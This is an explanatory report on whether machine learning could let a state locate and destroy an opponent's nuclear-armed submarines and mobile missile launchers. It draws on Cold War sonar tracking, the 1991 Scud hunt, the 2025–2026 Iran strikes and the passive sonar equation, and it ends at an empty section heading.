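# Can AI track nuclear-armed submarines and mobile missiles, and could limits on computing prevent it?

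## What must an attacker locate to disarm a nuclear state?

Nuclear-armed states deter attack by threatening to retaliate, and that threat depends on having weapons that would survive an opponent's first strike. Strategists call these weapons a second-strike force. A counterforce attack targets an opponent's nuclear weapons rather than its cities, and it would disarm the opponent if it destroyed every weapon before launch. No state has attempted such an attack on a nuclear-armed opponent.

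An attacker trying to disarm one of the largest nuclear powers would not know where to aim, because these states have kept many of their missiles on submarines since the 1960s, and Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks. Some analysts now argue that machine learning, applied to sonar, radar and satellite data, will make these weapons findable. Others expect physics, geography and deception to keep them hidden. The dispute also matters for arms control, because a treaty limiting AI computing might protect the weapons if computing is the main constraint on finding them, but would do little otherwise.

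### Silos, submarines and mobile launchers

*Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 Belfer Center policy brief by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, lists three ways to protect an arsenal: hardening, concealment and redundancy (having many weapons of several kinds).

A silo is a reinforced underground shaft that holds one missile. Its position is fixed and known, so an attacker doesn't have to search for it, and the silo relies on hardening for protection. Better missile accuracy has removed much of that protection. Lieber and Press estimated that a single warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 percent chance when they wrote. If warheads fail independently, aiming two at each silo would raise the chance to 99 percent. Silos still have the advantage of speed, since their crews may be able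 to fire before the attacking warheads land.

A ballistic-missile submarine (SSBN) is a nuclear-powered submarine that carries long-range nuclear missiles, and its safety depends almost entirely on staying hidden. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick 2025) describes two ways to deploy them. American boats sail alone in the Atlantic and Pacific, where they have access to tens of millions of square kilometers of ocean. Russian and Chinese boats are easier to detect, and their ports are close to the territory of American allies, so both navies keep them mainly in bastions. A bastion is an area of home waters, such as the Barents Sea or the South China Sea, where a state protects its missile submarines with aircraft, surface ships, mines and attack submarines (SSNs), which are nuclear-powered and hunt ships and other submarines.

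A mobile launcher is a vehicle that carries, raises and fires a ballistic missile. Military writers often call it a TEL, for transporter erector launcher. It is far more fragile than a silo, and its protection comes mainly from leaving its garrison and dispersing. In peacetime, many launchers sit in garrisons that anyone can find on commercial satellite images. Unlike submarines already at sea, these launchers need warning of an attack so that they can disperse in time.

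The usual public count of these forces is the Nuclear Notebook, a series that staff of the Federation of American Scientists write for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. *United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) counts 400 missiles in silos and roughly 970 warheads on submarine missiles, more than half of the warheads the country deploys. The United States has 14 Ohio-class missile submarines and no mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles.

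Russia has both nuclear-armed submarines and mobile missiles. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 missile submarines with 16 missiles each, and about 324 land-based intercontinental missiles. Of the land-based missiles, 18 are road-mobile Topol-M and about 207 are Yars, a newer type that has mobile and silo versions. Russia therefore has at most about 225 mobile launchers. The actual number is probably close to that, because only two sites have Yars missiles in silos, and conversion has barely started at one of them.

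Figures for China are less certain. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in the SIPRI Yearbook chapter *World nuclear forces*, estimate that China has about 620 warheads and more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States. They cite a Pentagon assessment that more than 100 missiles are now in three new silo fields. By public counts, China has about six nuclear-armed submarines, all Type 094, and around a hundred road-mobile intercontinental launchers. It also stores most of its warheads separately from the missiles, so an attacker who struck without warning would want to hit the storage depots as much as the mobile launchers.

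The attacker therefore has few objects to find, and fewer still on any given day. Kristensen and colleagues assume that about one Russian submarine of each of the two classes is in maintenance at any time, which leaves 11 armed boats. Stefanick assumes that satellites can detect a submarine in port or on the surface. The attacker's difficulty is finding perhaps a dozen or fewer submerged boats, and a couple of hundred trucks in a very large country.

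### From detection to strike

To destroy one hidden weapon, an attacker must complete five steps in order. The first is detection, which means only noticing an object, such as a faint tone in an underwater microphone or a bright patch in a radar image. The second is identification, which establishes what the object is, such as a launcher rather than a timber truck. The third is tracking, which means knowing its position continuously from then on. Fourth, someone must pass that position to the people who control the weapons. Fifth, the strike must arrive before the target moves out of reach. A launcher that drives off at 40 kilometers an hour can be anywhere within 20 kilometers half an hour later.

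In the early steps, a system can fail to report a real target (a missed detection) or report a target where there is none (a false alarm). Every detector, human or machine, reports a contact when the evidence passes some threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces missed detections, because the detector catches fainter submarines, but it also increases false alarms from whales and fishing boats. Stefanick calls this trade-off unavoidable and counts it among the reasons why better signal processing cannot in general make up for a quieter submarine. An improved algorithm can reduce both errors at once, but only by extracting information that the sensor recorded.

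A launcher that the system misses can fire back. A false alarm uses up a warhead, or the time of an attack submarine sent to investigate, and both are limited. By Stefanick's count, the US Navy had 50 attack submarines in service at the end of fiscal year 2022, divided about evenly between two oceans.

An attacker must complete all five steps in the chain, so their probabilities multiply. If each step succeeds 90 percent of the time, the whole chain succeeds only about 59 percent of the time. For the chain to succeed 90 percent of the time, each step must succeed about 98 percent of the time. A defender can choose which step to disrupt. The United States relies on the first, because the search area is so large that an opponent seldom detects anything. Russia and China cannot count on that, so they make the later steps dangerous. For example, an American submarine following a Russian one through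 a bastion has to survive there for as long as it needs to track it.

The attacker must complete the chain for nearly every weapon at nearly the same time. Kristensen and colleagues write that Russia keeps its silo and submarine missiles ready to launch within minutes. Russia's 2024 deterrence policy lists reliable data on an incoming ballistic missile attack as grounds for using nuclear weapons. The first explosion also warns every crew not yet under attack. If a system tracks each of 100 launchers 95 percent of the time, with gaps that fall at random, it will track all 100 at once only about 0.6 percent of the time.

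Pimpale (2026) writes in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that, besides locating the weapons, an attacker must prevent a launch on warning, destroy the silos, intercept whatever survives, and overcome its own leaders' reluctance to kill on such a scale.

### The argument that concealment is eroding

Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, gave the best-known statement of the view that hiding no longer works as it did. They wrote about technology in general, above all accuracy and remote sensing, and in their policy brief artificial intelligence appears as one item in a list of things that add to the effect. Later writers have moved it to the center. In its current form the argument has five premises:

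1. Sensors multiply, so more of the land and sea comes under observation, more often.
2. Algorithms read all the data from those sensors, including the bulk that no human analyst would ever look at.
3. The positions of submarines and launchers become known in time, while they are still correct.
4. Weapons are fast and accurate enough to use those positions.
5. The hider cannot restore concealment, whether by quieting, decoys, movement or attacks on the sensors.

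The conclusion needs all five, and the evidence for them is uneven.

There is good evidence that sensors are multiplying, at least in orbit. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, report that the number of satellites launched each year rose from about 100 in 2000–2010 to more than 2,800 in 2023, while the cost of reaching low orbit fell from about $65,000 per kilogram on the Space Shuttle to about $1,500 on the Falcon Heavy. A large share of the new satellites carry internet traffic and observe nothing, so the count exaggerates the growth in surveillance. It is also a poor guide to surveillance of the deep sea, where the main sensors are acoustic.

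Machine learning is relevant to the second premise. *AI and ISR*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum (ISR stands for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance), argues that launchers were safe partly because analysts could not search so much ground and raw data in time, and that machine learning is unusually good at separating signal from noise.

Tracking submarines and mobile missiles with AI also requires computing, which engineers count in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Training compute is all the operations used to produce a model, for instance by showing it labeled radar images until it can pick out a launcher. Inference compute is what the finished model uses each time it runs, in this case on every new image or stretch of sonar recording. Training is done once per model, while inference compute grows with the number of sensors and the hours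 they run, so a limit on one need not restrict the other.

Lieber and Press are more guarded about the third premise than some of the people who cite them. In their Belfer Center brief, they grant that finding concealed forces, especially mobile ones, "remains a major challenge", and claim only that hiding is getting harder. Paul Bracken goes further in *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), a report for the Foreign Policy Research Institute. In his view, the United States and others are increasingly able to attack mobile nuclear deterrent forces.

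The fourth premise is the easiest to accept. Pimpale notes that an attacker who knows the accurate, current position of a submarine or launcher can easily destroy it, and few people on either side of the debate dispute this.

Most of the disagreement is about the fifth premise. Fetter and Sankaran expect the same technologies to give the hider new means of deception and better communication and warning. Stefanick argues that a navy can install and maintain sensors and underwater drones far more easily near its own coast than in a distant ocean. He therefore expects this equipment to protect missile submarines sooner than it threatens them, and he thinks the submarines will remain reliable second-strike forces for 20 years and beyond. Lieber and Press write that the most powerful states should still be able to field survivable forces, while weaker ones with small arsenals will struggle. On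 their account, the premise can be true of a poor state with a few dozen launchers but not of Russia.

Pimpale reaches the same conclusion with a different argument. He expects AI to matter mainly by doing engineering work. He predicts that by the mid-2030s it could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware by a factor of ten. A state with a lead in AI could then afford more radar satellites, underwater drones and missile interceptors than anyone can pay for today. On this account, the computing used to train and run general-purpose models matters much more than image-reading software. The forecast is speculative. His figures for intellectual labor's share of the cost come largely from the accounts of two space launch companies, which are weak evidence about naval drones.

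### How many weapons survive

To see how good tracking would have to be, suppose a state has 100 launchers in the field and an attacker destroys each one independently with probability *p*, which covers every step from detection to strike. On average, 100 × (1 − *p*) launchers survive, and the chance that none survives is *p*¹⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
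|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | about 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 1 | about 37% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | about 90% |

A system that works against each launcher 90 percent of the time, which would be remarkable in most military tasks, still makes retaliation almost certain. Even at 99 percent, the attacker is more likely than not to face at least one surviving launcher. To have a 90 percent chance of getting them all, the system can fail only about once in a thousand attempts.

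An attacker would have fewer submarines than mobile launchers to destroy, but missing one would be worse. If all 11 armed Russian submarines were at sea and the attacker destroyed each with probability 0.9, the chance of destroying all of them would be about 31 percent, far higher than for 100 launchers. A Yars missile carries at most three warheads, so ten surviving launchers could fire up to 30. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia has 704 warheads deployed on submarines, an average of 64 per armed boat, so one missed submarine would do more damage than ten missed launchers.

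Analysts disagree about whether the attacker must destroy every weapon. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS), describes an optimistic school of thought in which even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly, because a small probability of nuclear retaliation is frightening enough. On that view, 0.99 is far too low. But an attacker confident that its missile defenses would intercept ten missiles could accept a lower *p*.

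All of these figures depend on the assumption that failures are independent, meaning that missing one launcher does not make the attacker more likely to miss the next. That assumption is doubtful when a single algorithm reads every image. For example, a model trained on pictures of uncovered launchers may miss the whole force if the army issues a new camouflage net.

When attacks on different launchers can fail together, complete success becomes far more likely for the same average performance, and near-total failure becomes a serious possibility. Suppose instead that the attacker's system works as designed with probability 0.9, in which case it destroys each launcher with probability 0.99. Otherwise, the defender has found a trick that defeats the system, and that probability drops to 0.09. The average chance of destroying a given launcher is still 0.9, and the expected number of survivors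 is still 10. But the chance that none survives rises from 0.003 percent to about 33 percent, and there is a one in ten chance that about 91 launchers survive.

The attacker would have trouble learning in advance which case applied, because a launcher that the model misses does not appear in its output. The attacker could compare the number of tracks with the number of launchers the opponent is known to own, but that number is getting harder for the United States and Russia to know about each other. The New START treaty required both to exchange such data, but Russia has released none since September 2022 and the treaty expired in February 2026. Even a matching total would not show that the model had found every launcher, since 100 tracks could be 92 launchers and eight decoys.

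## Have states ever tracked an enemy's submarines or mobile missiles?

The United States tracked Soviet missile submarines during the Cold War, sometimes for weeks at a time. States have had less success against mobile missiles on land. In Iraq in 1991 and in Iran in 2026, attackers who controlled the air bombed mobile launchers for more than five weeks, but both defenders could still fire missiles at the end.

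In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), the political scientists Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green argue that the United States built substantial means of tracking submarines and mobile missiles during and after the Cold War, and that second-strike forces have been far more vulnerable than most analysts accept. Their evidence includes early spying and overflights, seabed microphones, sonar towed behind ships, drones, and satellites that intercept radio signals.

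They argue that American intelligence for counterforce was "far better than most knowledgeable experts have believed", but this leaves open whether it was good enough to disarm the Soviet Union. Ross (2015), who reviewed their work favorably in *Article Review 41*, notes that they warn readers not to confuse their argument with stronger ones. He also expects critics to object to how often they describe American capabilities with words such as "likely" and "could have".

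### Listening for Soviet submarines

Radar and light fade quickly in seawater, while low-frequency sound can travel very far, so navies hunt submarines mainly with sonar. Passive sonar picks up the sound a vessel makes. Active sonar sends out sound and detects the echo, but the outgoing sound also reveals the searcher.

In the late 1940s, oceanographers found natural channels in the ocean that trap low-frequency sound. The US Navy used these channels in its Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS), a network of seabed microphones connected by cable to processing centers on shore. *Fluid Foundations* (Mendenhall, 2018) describes how the network grew. By 1958 it covered the eastern seaboard of the United States, Hawaii and part of the Pacific coast. By 1965 it spanned the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, which Soviet submarines had to cross to reach the open Atlantic. By the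 1970s the Navy had more than 20 installations around the world, including one at the Strait of Gibraltar.

SOSUS mostly handled detection, the first step in the chain. It could place a submarine within a stretch of ocean, but not precisely enough to aim a weapon. Navy ships and patrol aircraft then searched that area with radar and active sonar. An attack submarine could also follow the Soviet boat, normally using only passive sonar to avoid revealing itself. In 1978, for example, USS Batfish trailed a Soviet Yankee-class missile submarine in the Atlantic for about six weeks.

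Trailing worked because the Soviet boats were noisier than the American ones. A nuclear submarine's power plant makes noise even when the boat is still, and American designers learned to quiet that machinery earlier. A crew that can hear its target from farther away than it can be heard may follow unnoticed for weeks. Geography also helped, because the first modern Soviet missile submarines, which went to sea in 1968, carried missiles of such short range that the boats had to sail past the American microphones to threaten the United States.

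The Soviet Union had much less success tracking American submarines. By Mendenhall's account, the first American missile submarines were completely invulnerable to Soviet forces in 1961. The Soviet Union responded with large programs to find them, but these achieved little, and its seabed arrays were inferior to SOSUS. The public record of sustained tracking at sea therefore consists largely of the US Navy tracking Soviet submarines when it had a large technical lead over the Soviet Union.

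### How the Soviet navy regained concealment

The Soviet navy first protected its missile submarines by keeping them close to home. It moved them into bastions in the mid-1970s, once its missiles had enough range to reach the United States from home waters, so the submarines no longer had to cross the SOSUS lines. The Americans might still detect them, but to locate them exactly, they had to send an attack submarine into the heavily defended Barents Sea.

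The Soviet Union then made its submarines quieter. John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer, sold naval secrets to Moscow from 1967 to 1985, and Mendenhall writes that what he revealed about SOSUS may have sped up Soviet investment in quieter boats. By the early 1980s, Soviet submarines were clearly harder to hear. One American admiral predicted that "at some point, nobody will be able to find a submarine with anything." In the mid-1980s the US Navy added ships that towed strings of microphones hundreds of meters long, and it processed their recordings together with those from the seabed. The new ships helped somewhat, but both sides' submarines still had the advantage when the Cold War ended.

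Stefanick recounts that the US Navy openly stated in its Maritime Strategy of 1986 that its attack submarines would enter the bastions and threaten Soviet missile submarines in every phase of a war. The Navy had 96 attack submarines in 1985, nearly twice as many as in 2022, although the Soviet Union also had several times as many missile submarines as Russia has now. The plan was to sink the missile submarines one by one during a long conventional war, which would have reduced the number of Soviet missiles without preventing retaliation. It would also have given Soviet leaders time to decide whether to fire the missiles before losing them.

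Even optimists about American tracking don't claim that it could have disarmed the Soviet fleet. Mendenhall, drawing on Long and Green, writes that no assessment concludes that the United States could locate Soviet missile submarines with enough certainty to make a first strike attractive. But she argues that concealment at sea depends on technology that keeps changing, and that Cold War success made navies complacent.

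### Two recent incidents at sea

In February 2009, the British missile submarine HMS Vanguard and the French missile submarine Le Triomphant collided underwater in the Atlantic while on patrol. Evidently neither crew heard the other in time. Stefanick writes that nuclear submarines have long been so hard for other submarines to detect that they occasionally collide, and that passive detection ranges appear to be shrinking for all submarines.

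The collision is good evidence that two quiet submarines can fail to detect each other at very short range, but weaker evidence about whether a deliberate hunt would succeed. Missile submarines avoid active sonar and try to stay away from other vessels. A hunter, by contrast, would search for a particular target and use aircraft, surface ships and active sonar.

Surveillance was more successful during a Russian operation in the North Atlantic that lasted more than a month, which British Defence Secretary John Healey disclosed in April 2026. According to SlashGear's *$120M 'Atlantic Net' Will Hunt Russian Submarines That Could Attack Underwater Cables*, two of the three submarines involved belonged to GUGI, the Russian defense ministry's directorate for deep-sea research, and loitered over undersea infrastructure. The third was an Akula-class attack submarine, which Britain suspected was a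 decoy.

If Healey's account is right, Britain had identified all three boats and knew where two of them were operating. None of them carried ballistic missiles, however, and the two GUGI boats were working near cables whose positions Britain knew, where a missile submarine on patrol would have no reason to go. The suspected decoy also illustrates a risk for any navy with few ships, which may follow the wrong submarine and lose track of a more important one. Governments also choose which operations to disclose. Britain would be unlikely to announce that it had lost track of a submarine, and it might not know about those it never detected.

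### The 1991 search for Scud launchers

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scuds, inaccurate liquid-fueled missiles with conventional warheads, at Israel and Saudi Arabia. The American-led coalition had identified 64 fixed launch positions in western Iraq, and its aircraft destroyed or disabled them in the first days of the war. But Iraq never tried to use them and fired from mobile launchers instead.

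Commanders had not expected the mobile launchers to matter much. They turned their attention to the launchers only four days into the campaign, after the political effect of even a few missiles had become obvious, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*. Allied aircraft then flew 2,493 sorties against Scud targets, most in the first three weeks, according to the magazine's *Scud War, Round Two*. British and American commandos also searched on the ground and marked targets with lasers for aircraft. One team in western Iraq reported nine mobile launchers under a highway bridge.

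American commanders announced during the war that aircraft had destroyed 16 mobile launchers. Iraq said the aircraft had hit none. UN inspectors found no hard evidence that an air attack had destroyed any mobile launcher, and many of the vehicles that pilots hit turned out to be fuel trucks. Time later reported that the Pentagon had conceded that the damage "was less than we previously thought."

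No airstrike is confirmed to have destroyed an Iraqi mobile missile launcher, but some may have. Iraq had a motive to deny its losses and could haul away a wreck before anyone inspected it. The US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), a study by civilian and military analysts under the political scientist Eliot Cohen, was written without access to Iraqi records that might have settled the question.

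The survey still called the Scud hunt "undoubtedly the most frustrating and least satisfactory aspect of the air campaign", in a passage quoted in secretaryrofdefenserock's *Square Peg in a Round Hole*. It counted 88 Scud launches, so the coalition flew about 28 sorties for every missile that Iraq fired. Unusually bad weather for most of the war made it harder to see from the air. Iraq also used decoys and kept its launchers in areas with plenty of other traffic, so pilots could find vehicles in the desert but often could not tell which ones were launchers.

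The hunt may have done more to slow the launchers than to destroy them. According to a declassified Air Force account in GulfLINK (1996), a Pentagon archive on the war, launches averaged five a day in the first ten days and one a day in the remaining 33. The account attributes the drop to the intensity of the search, since crews that have to hide can't fire as often. But the deadliest attack came near the end, on 25 February, when a Scud hit an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 people. An attacker hunting nuclear missiles could not count a drop from five launches a day to one as success.

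### Iranian launchers in 2025 and 2026

Sensors and weapons improved greatly after 1991, and the main test of those improvements has been in Iran. Israel attacked Iranian missile launchers during a 12-day air war in June 2025 and claimed to have put about half or more of them out of action. But in early 2026 Israel estimated that Iran had 470 launchers. Either Iran had rebuilt its force within eight months, or Israel had overestimated how many launchers it had destroyed, or both.

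The second campaign was larger. American and Israeli strikes lasted from 28 February until a ceasefire on 8 April, according to *US intelligence shows Iran retains significant missile capabilities* (Turan, 2026). On 9 March, President Trump said that Iran's missiles were "down to a scatter". That month, Israel said it had destroyed or disabled about 60 percent of the 470 launchers, according to QOSHE's *US intelligence said to assess around half of Iran's missile launchers*.

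After five weeks of bombing, American intelligence assessed that roughly half of Iran's launchers were still intact, according to three sources cited by Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues in *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say*. Ynetnews' *US intelligence* gives this figure alongside an Israeli estimate that only about 25 percent were operational. The figures differ partly because the Israeli one left out launchers buried under rubble, while the American one included at least some of them.

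Iranian crews dug many buried launchers out of struck bunkers and used them again, Ynetnews (2026) reported, citing a *New York Times* account. American officials found it hard to establish how many launchers had been inside the bunkers. Prothom Alo's *মার্কিন হামলায় ক্ষতিগ্রস্ত বাংকার দ্রুত সারিয়ে ক্ষেপণাস্ত্র ছুড়ছে ইরান*, a Bengali account of the same intelligence, adds that Iran restored some sites within hours and that Iranian decoys left the United States unsure how many real launchers it had hit.

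By early May, the American estimate of Iran's remaining arsenal was higher than during the bombing. Iran still fielded about 70 percent of its mobile launchers, according to classified assessments described in Khaleej Times' *US intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026). That is about 330 launchers if Israel's starting figure of 470 was right. Part of the recovery probably came after 8 April, when crews could dig without being bombed.

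Public claims about Iran's missile stockpile also differed from intelligence estimates. In late March, the United States could confirm the destruction of only about a third of Iran's missiles, with another third probably destroyed or buried, according to Reuters reporting summarized in 444's *Az USA szerint Irán rakétáinak csak harmadát sikerült biztosan megsemmisíteni* (2026). Trump said in June that 21 or 22 percent remained, as AFP's *Trump says Iran has '22 percent' of missiles left* reported. That same week, Kuwait said it had intercepted 30 Iranian ballistic missiles. In November, *הערכת המודיעין שסותרת את ההצהרות על "השמדה"* (בן ארי, 2026) reported an American estimate of 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, at least half the prewar stock.

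These estimates come from the intelligence services of the states that carried out the attack, mostly through anonymous officials, so none of them is strictly independent. They are still more credible than the public claims because they contradict what those officials' own governments wanted to announce.

The campaign did suppress Iranian fire. A Pentagon official said in March that missile and drone attacks had fallen by about 90 percent since the start of the war. But a Western official estimated that Iran was still firing about 15 to 30 ballistic missiles a day in early April.

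Poor tracking does not explain all of this. In many cases, the attackers knew where the tunnels were and chose to seal the entrances, partly because they had too few bombs that could reach the chambers underneath, according to officials in Ynetnews' *Iran regained operational access to about 70% of missile launchers*. In those cases the strike failed, and better image analysis would not have helped.

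These accounts of the damage also contain little about AI. They describe rubble, decoys and shortages of munitions, and they mention satellite images among the evidence but don't specify whether a person or an algorithm searched them. Both attackers may well have used machine learning to sort images or suggest targets. But neither government has published a comparison of how many launchers it found with machine learning and how many it would have found without it, which would be needed to measure how much the technology helped.

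### Do these results apply to a nuclear power?

A disarming strike would have to do far better than either air campaign. Based on the Israeli estimate that 25 percent of launchers were operational, the 2026 campaign had disabled each launcher with a probability of about 0.75. That rate would leave 25 launchers in a force of 100, and the rate implied by the American estimate in May would leave 70. To disarm a force of that size, a strike would need to disable each launcher with a probability of about 0.999.

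The attackers in Iraq and Iran also had advantages that they would lack against Russia or China. Their aircraft could fly over the launchers' hiding places for weeks, look again after a miss and bomb the same site twice. Against a state with strong air defenses, they would first have to fight their way in, which would warn the launcher crews to disperse. The defender could also fire nuclear weapons during the search. Iraq and Iran had none, so the attackers could miss launchers on the first day and keep looking without risking a nuclear strike.

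In other respects, a nuclear attacker could do more than these campaigns achieved. A nuclear warhead can wreck a truck from a few kilometers away, so the attacker would not need to know the truck's position nearly as precisely as a pilot with a guided bomb does. Nuclear warheads could also collapse tunnels that conventional bombs only sealed. A surprise attack might catch many launchers in their garrisons, before they disperse and become harder to find. Russia and China each have fewer mobile intercontinental launchers than Iran had launchers in 2026. North Korea, however, has far more mobile launchers than Iraq ever had, according to The National Interest's *The First Gulf War Shows How Hard It Is* (2020).

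Peacetime intelligence may be a better guide than wartime bombing, and this is Long and Green's strongest argument. The United States had years to learn where Soviet launchers were based, how they moved and when their crews used the radio. The coalition had about five months before the air war to learn the same things about Iraq's launchers. But the United States never attacked on the basis of its Soviet tracks, so nobody can say how many would have been correct at the moment of a strike, after the launchers had dispersed for war and stopped transmitting.

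The Cold War successes at sea apply today only to boats that are still noisy relative to their hunters. By Stefanick's account, Russian and Chinese missile submarines are still easier to detect than American ones, so some of the old advantage remains. But it is smaller than it was against the Soviet boats of the 1970s, and the bastions remain. Following one submarine for six weeks also does not show that a state could follow every armed boat on the same day.

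Secrecy makes all of these judgments less certain. A navy that could follow every enemy missile submarine would have a strong reason to hide that ability, so the lack of a public case is weak evidence that it has never happened. Such an advantage is also hard to keep once the enemy learns of it. When Soviet leaders understood that the United States could hear their submarines, they moved them closer to home and built quieter ones.

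## What can machine learning add to submarine detection?

Machine learning can make a passive sonar somewhat more sensitive and help a crew tell a submarine from other sources of noise. Both improvements are useful, but a submarine's speed, the season and the shape of the seabed affect detection far more. A submarine also disturbs the sea surface and the earth's magnetic field, but these disturbances are so weak at a distance that better software can do little to help detect them.

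### How far a single sonar can hear

A passive sonar consists of underwater microphones (hydrophones) and a processor. A submarine's pumps, turbines and shafts turn at steady rates and produce tones at particular frequencies, called narrowband sound. Its propeller and the water flowing past its hull add broadband sound, a hiss across many frequencies. The processor sorts incoming sound by direction and frequency and compares each component with the background. On a plot of frequency against time, a steady tone appears as a thin line, which a trained operator can spot even when the tone is too faint to hear.

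Engineers use the passive sonar equation to predict whether a sonar will detect a given submarine:

signal excess = source level − transmission loss − noise level + array gain − detection threshold

Every term is in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which adding 3 decibels roughly doubles the power and adding 10 multiplies it by ten.

- Source level is the loudness of the submarine, which engineers state for a distance of one meter.
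- Transmission loss is the weakening of the sound on its way to the sonar.
- Noise level is the background from ships, waves, animals and the vessel that carries the sonar.
- Array gain is the benefit of combining many hydrophones, so that sound from one direction adds up while noise from other directions partly cancels.
- Detection threshold is how far the signal must stand out from the remaining noise before the system reports a contact, given the rates of missed detections and false alarms that its users accept.

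If the signal excess is above zero, the sonar will probably detect the submarine.

A rough example uses a source level of 120 decibels for the Type 094 missile submarine, from a Chinese report of the early 2000s quoted by Stefanick. With an assumed noise level of 75 decibels, an array gain of 20 and a threshold of 5, the sonar can detect the submarine if the transmission loss is no more than 120 − 75 + 20 − 5 = 60 decibels. If sound spreads evenly in all directions, the loss is 20 × log₁₀(*r*), where *r* is the distance in meters. The loss reaches 60 decibels at 1,000 meters, so the detection range is about a kilometer.

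Real estimates vary widely. Chinese naval researchers calculated in 2021 how far two American systems could hear Chinese submarines in the Miyako Strait, a 250-kilometer gap in Japan's southwestern island chain. Stefanick reproduces their results:

| American system | Type of sound | Slow submarine | Fast submarine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Array towed by a ship | Broadband | 1–3 km | 3–46 km |
| Array towed by a ship | Narrowband | 1–6 km | 4–49 km |
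| SOSUS seabed array | Broadband | 5–52 km | 50–89 km |
| SOSUS seabed array | Narrowband | 30–63 km | 52–90 km |

Missile submarines patrol slowly, so the ranges for a slow submarine are the relevant ones. These ranges are modeled, not measured, and would be much shorter in shallow water, where sound usually weakens more. The same slow submarine may be audible to a seabed array at 30 kilometers but to a towed array at only 1 kilometer. The choice and position of the sensor can therefore matter more than how the recording is processed.

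### The two terms that software can improve

Software can improve detection only by raising the array gain and lowering the detection threshold. It cannot make the submarine louder, shorten the path the sound travels or make the sea quieter.

A simple processor listens in one direction by delaying each hydrophone's signal by the right amount and adding the signals together. This works best when noise arrives evenly from all sides. In practice, much of the noise comes from a few nearby ships, and adaptive methods that predate modern machine learning can estimate where it comes from and suppress it. A neural network might do better where the seabed and layers of warm and cold water bend sound in ways that simple delays don't account for.

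A neural network can lower the detection threshold by learning how a submarine's tones drift and fade. If it can also recognize the tones of a fishing boat, the crew can accept fainter contacts without more false alarms. Stefanick judges from the published work that the most successful systems combine neural networks with ocean physics and conventional signal processing.

Statistical theory limits how much machine learning can improve detection. For a given signal in a given kind of noise, the best possible detector compares how probable the recording would be with and without a submarine. No algorithm can do better on the same recording, however much computing it uses. Machine learning can only close the gap between that limit and what navies' processors already achieve, and navies don't publish how large the gap is.

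A navy can also gain sensitivity without better algorithms. Doubling the number of hydrophones adds about 3 decibels if the noise at each one is independent. Listening four times as long adds about the same if the processor simply sums the energy it receives. But Stefanick points out that longer arrays need longer vehicles or more careful maneuvering, and that long listening is impractical when the situation is changing quickly. The ocean also scrambles sound over time and distance, so adding hydrophones or listening longer eventually stops helping. An algorithm that gained 3 decibels would match a doubled array without the extra hardware.

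Machine learning may help more with false alarms. A sonar search of a large, noisy area involves thousands or millions of yes-or-no decisions an hour. At a million decisions an hour, an error rate of one in 100,000 produces ten false alarms an hour. If a crew needs half an hour to dismiss each one, an hour of searching creates five hours of work. Stefanick's rule of thumb is that false alarms hardly slow a search if their number per hour, multiplied by the hours needed to dismiss each, is well below one. An algorithm that cut the half hour to one minute would save as much work as one that prevented 29 of every 30 false alarms.

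Navies are already trying to use AI to handle more data. Patrol aircraft drop floating hydrophones, called sonobuoys, which together pick up more sound than a small crew can follow. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that the members of AUKUS, a defense partnership of Australia, Britain and the United States, plan to run AI algorithms on the P-8A Poseidon patrol aircraft to process this data.

### What 3 decibels are worth

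How much better processing extends detection range depends on how sound spreads. In deep, uniform water, sound spreads in all directions and its intensity falls with the square of the distance, so an improvement of *G* decibels multiplies the range by 10^(*G*/20), or about 1.4 for 3 decibels. Where the surface and seabed confine the sound, or where it travels along a natural channel, it spreads only sideways and its intensity falls in proportion to distance. The same improvement then multiplies the range by 10^(*G*/10), or about 2 for 3 decibels.

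The sonar in the example above would therefore detect the submarine at 1.4 to 2 kilometers instead of 1. The actual range would usually be less than 2 kilometers, because seawater absorbs some sound and the seabed absorbs and scatters more. Doubling the range also doubles the width of the strip a searcher covers, but even the wider strip is narrow compared with an ocean.

Natural variation in the sea is often much larger than 3 decibels. In the deep central South China Sea, background noise can differ by a factor of 100, or 20 decibels, between winter and summer. East of Hainan Island, where China bases missile submarines, transmission loss can change by 20 to 30 decibels with a small change in direction. If sound spreads in all directions, a 20-decibel change multiplies or divides the detection range by ten. In the Barents Sea, growing ship traffic has recently raised noise by about 10 decibels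 per decade, so about three years of that growth would cancel a 3-decibel gain.

Better processing also helps the submarine that is hiding. Suppose a hunter can hear a missile submarine at 2 kilometers, while the missile submarine can hear the hunter at 3. If better processing gives both navies 3 decibels and sound spreads in all directions, the ranges grow to 2.8 and 4.2 kilometers, and the missile submarine still hears the hunter first. To change that order, the hunter needs better algorithms than the missile submarine, by enough to outweigh any difference in how quiet the two boats are.

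Active sonar gains less from the same improvement because the sound loses strength on the way out and again on the way back. Three decibels multiply the range by only about 1.2 if sound spreads in all directions, or 1.4 if it spreads only sideways. Stefanick expects active sonar to become more important as submarines get quieter, but its range is also limited. At 10 kilohertz in the Yellow Sea, it is about 3.5 to 5 kilometers, depending on the season and the depth of the sonar. Hull coatings absorb part of the incoming sound, and the submarine's crew can usually hear the sonar well before it can detect them. A classifier could help separate a hull's echo from those of rocks and fish, but it would not stop the crew from hearing the sonar first.

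### Teaching a network to recognize vessels

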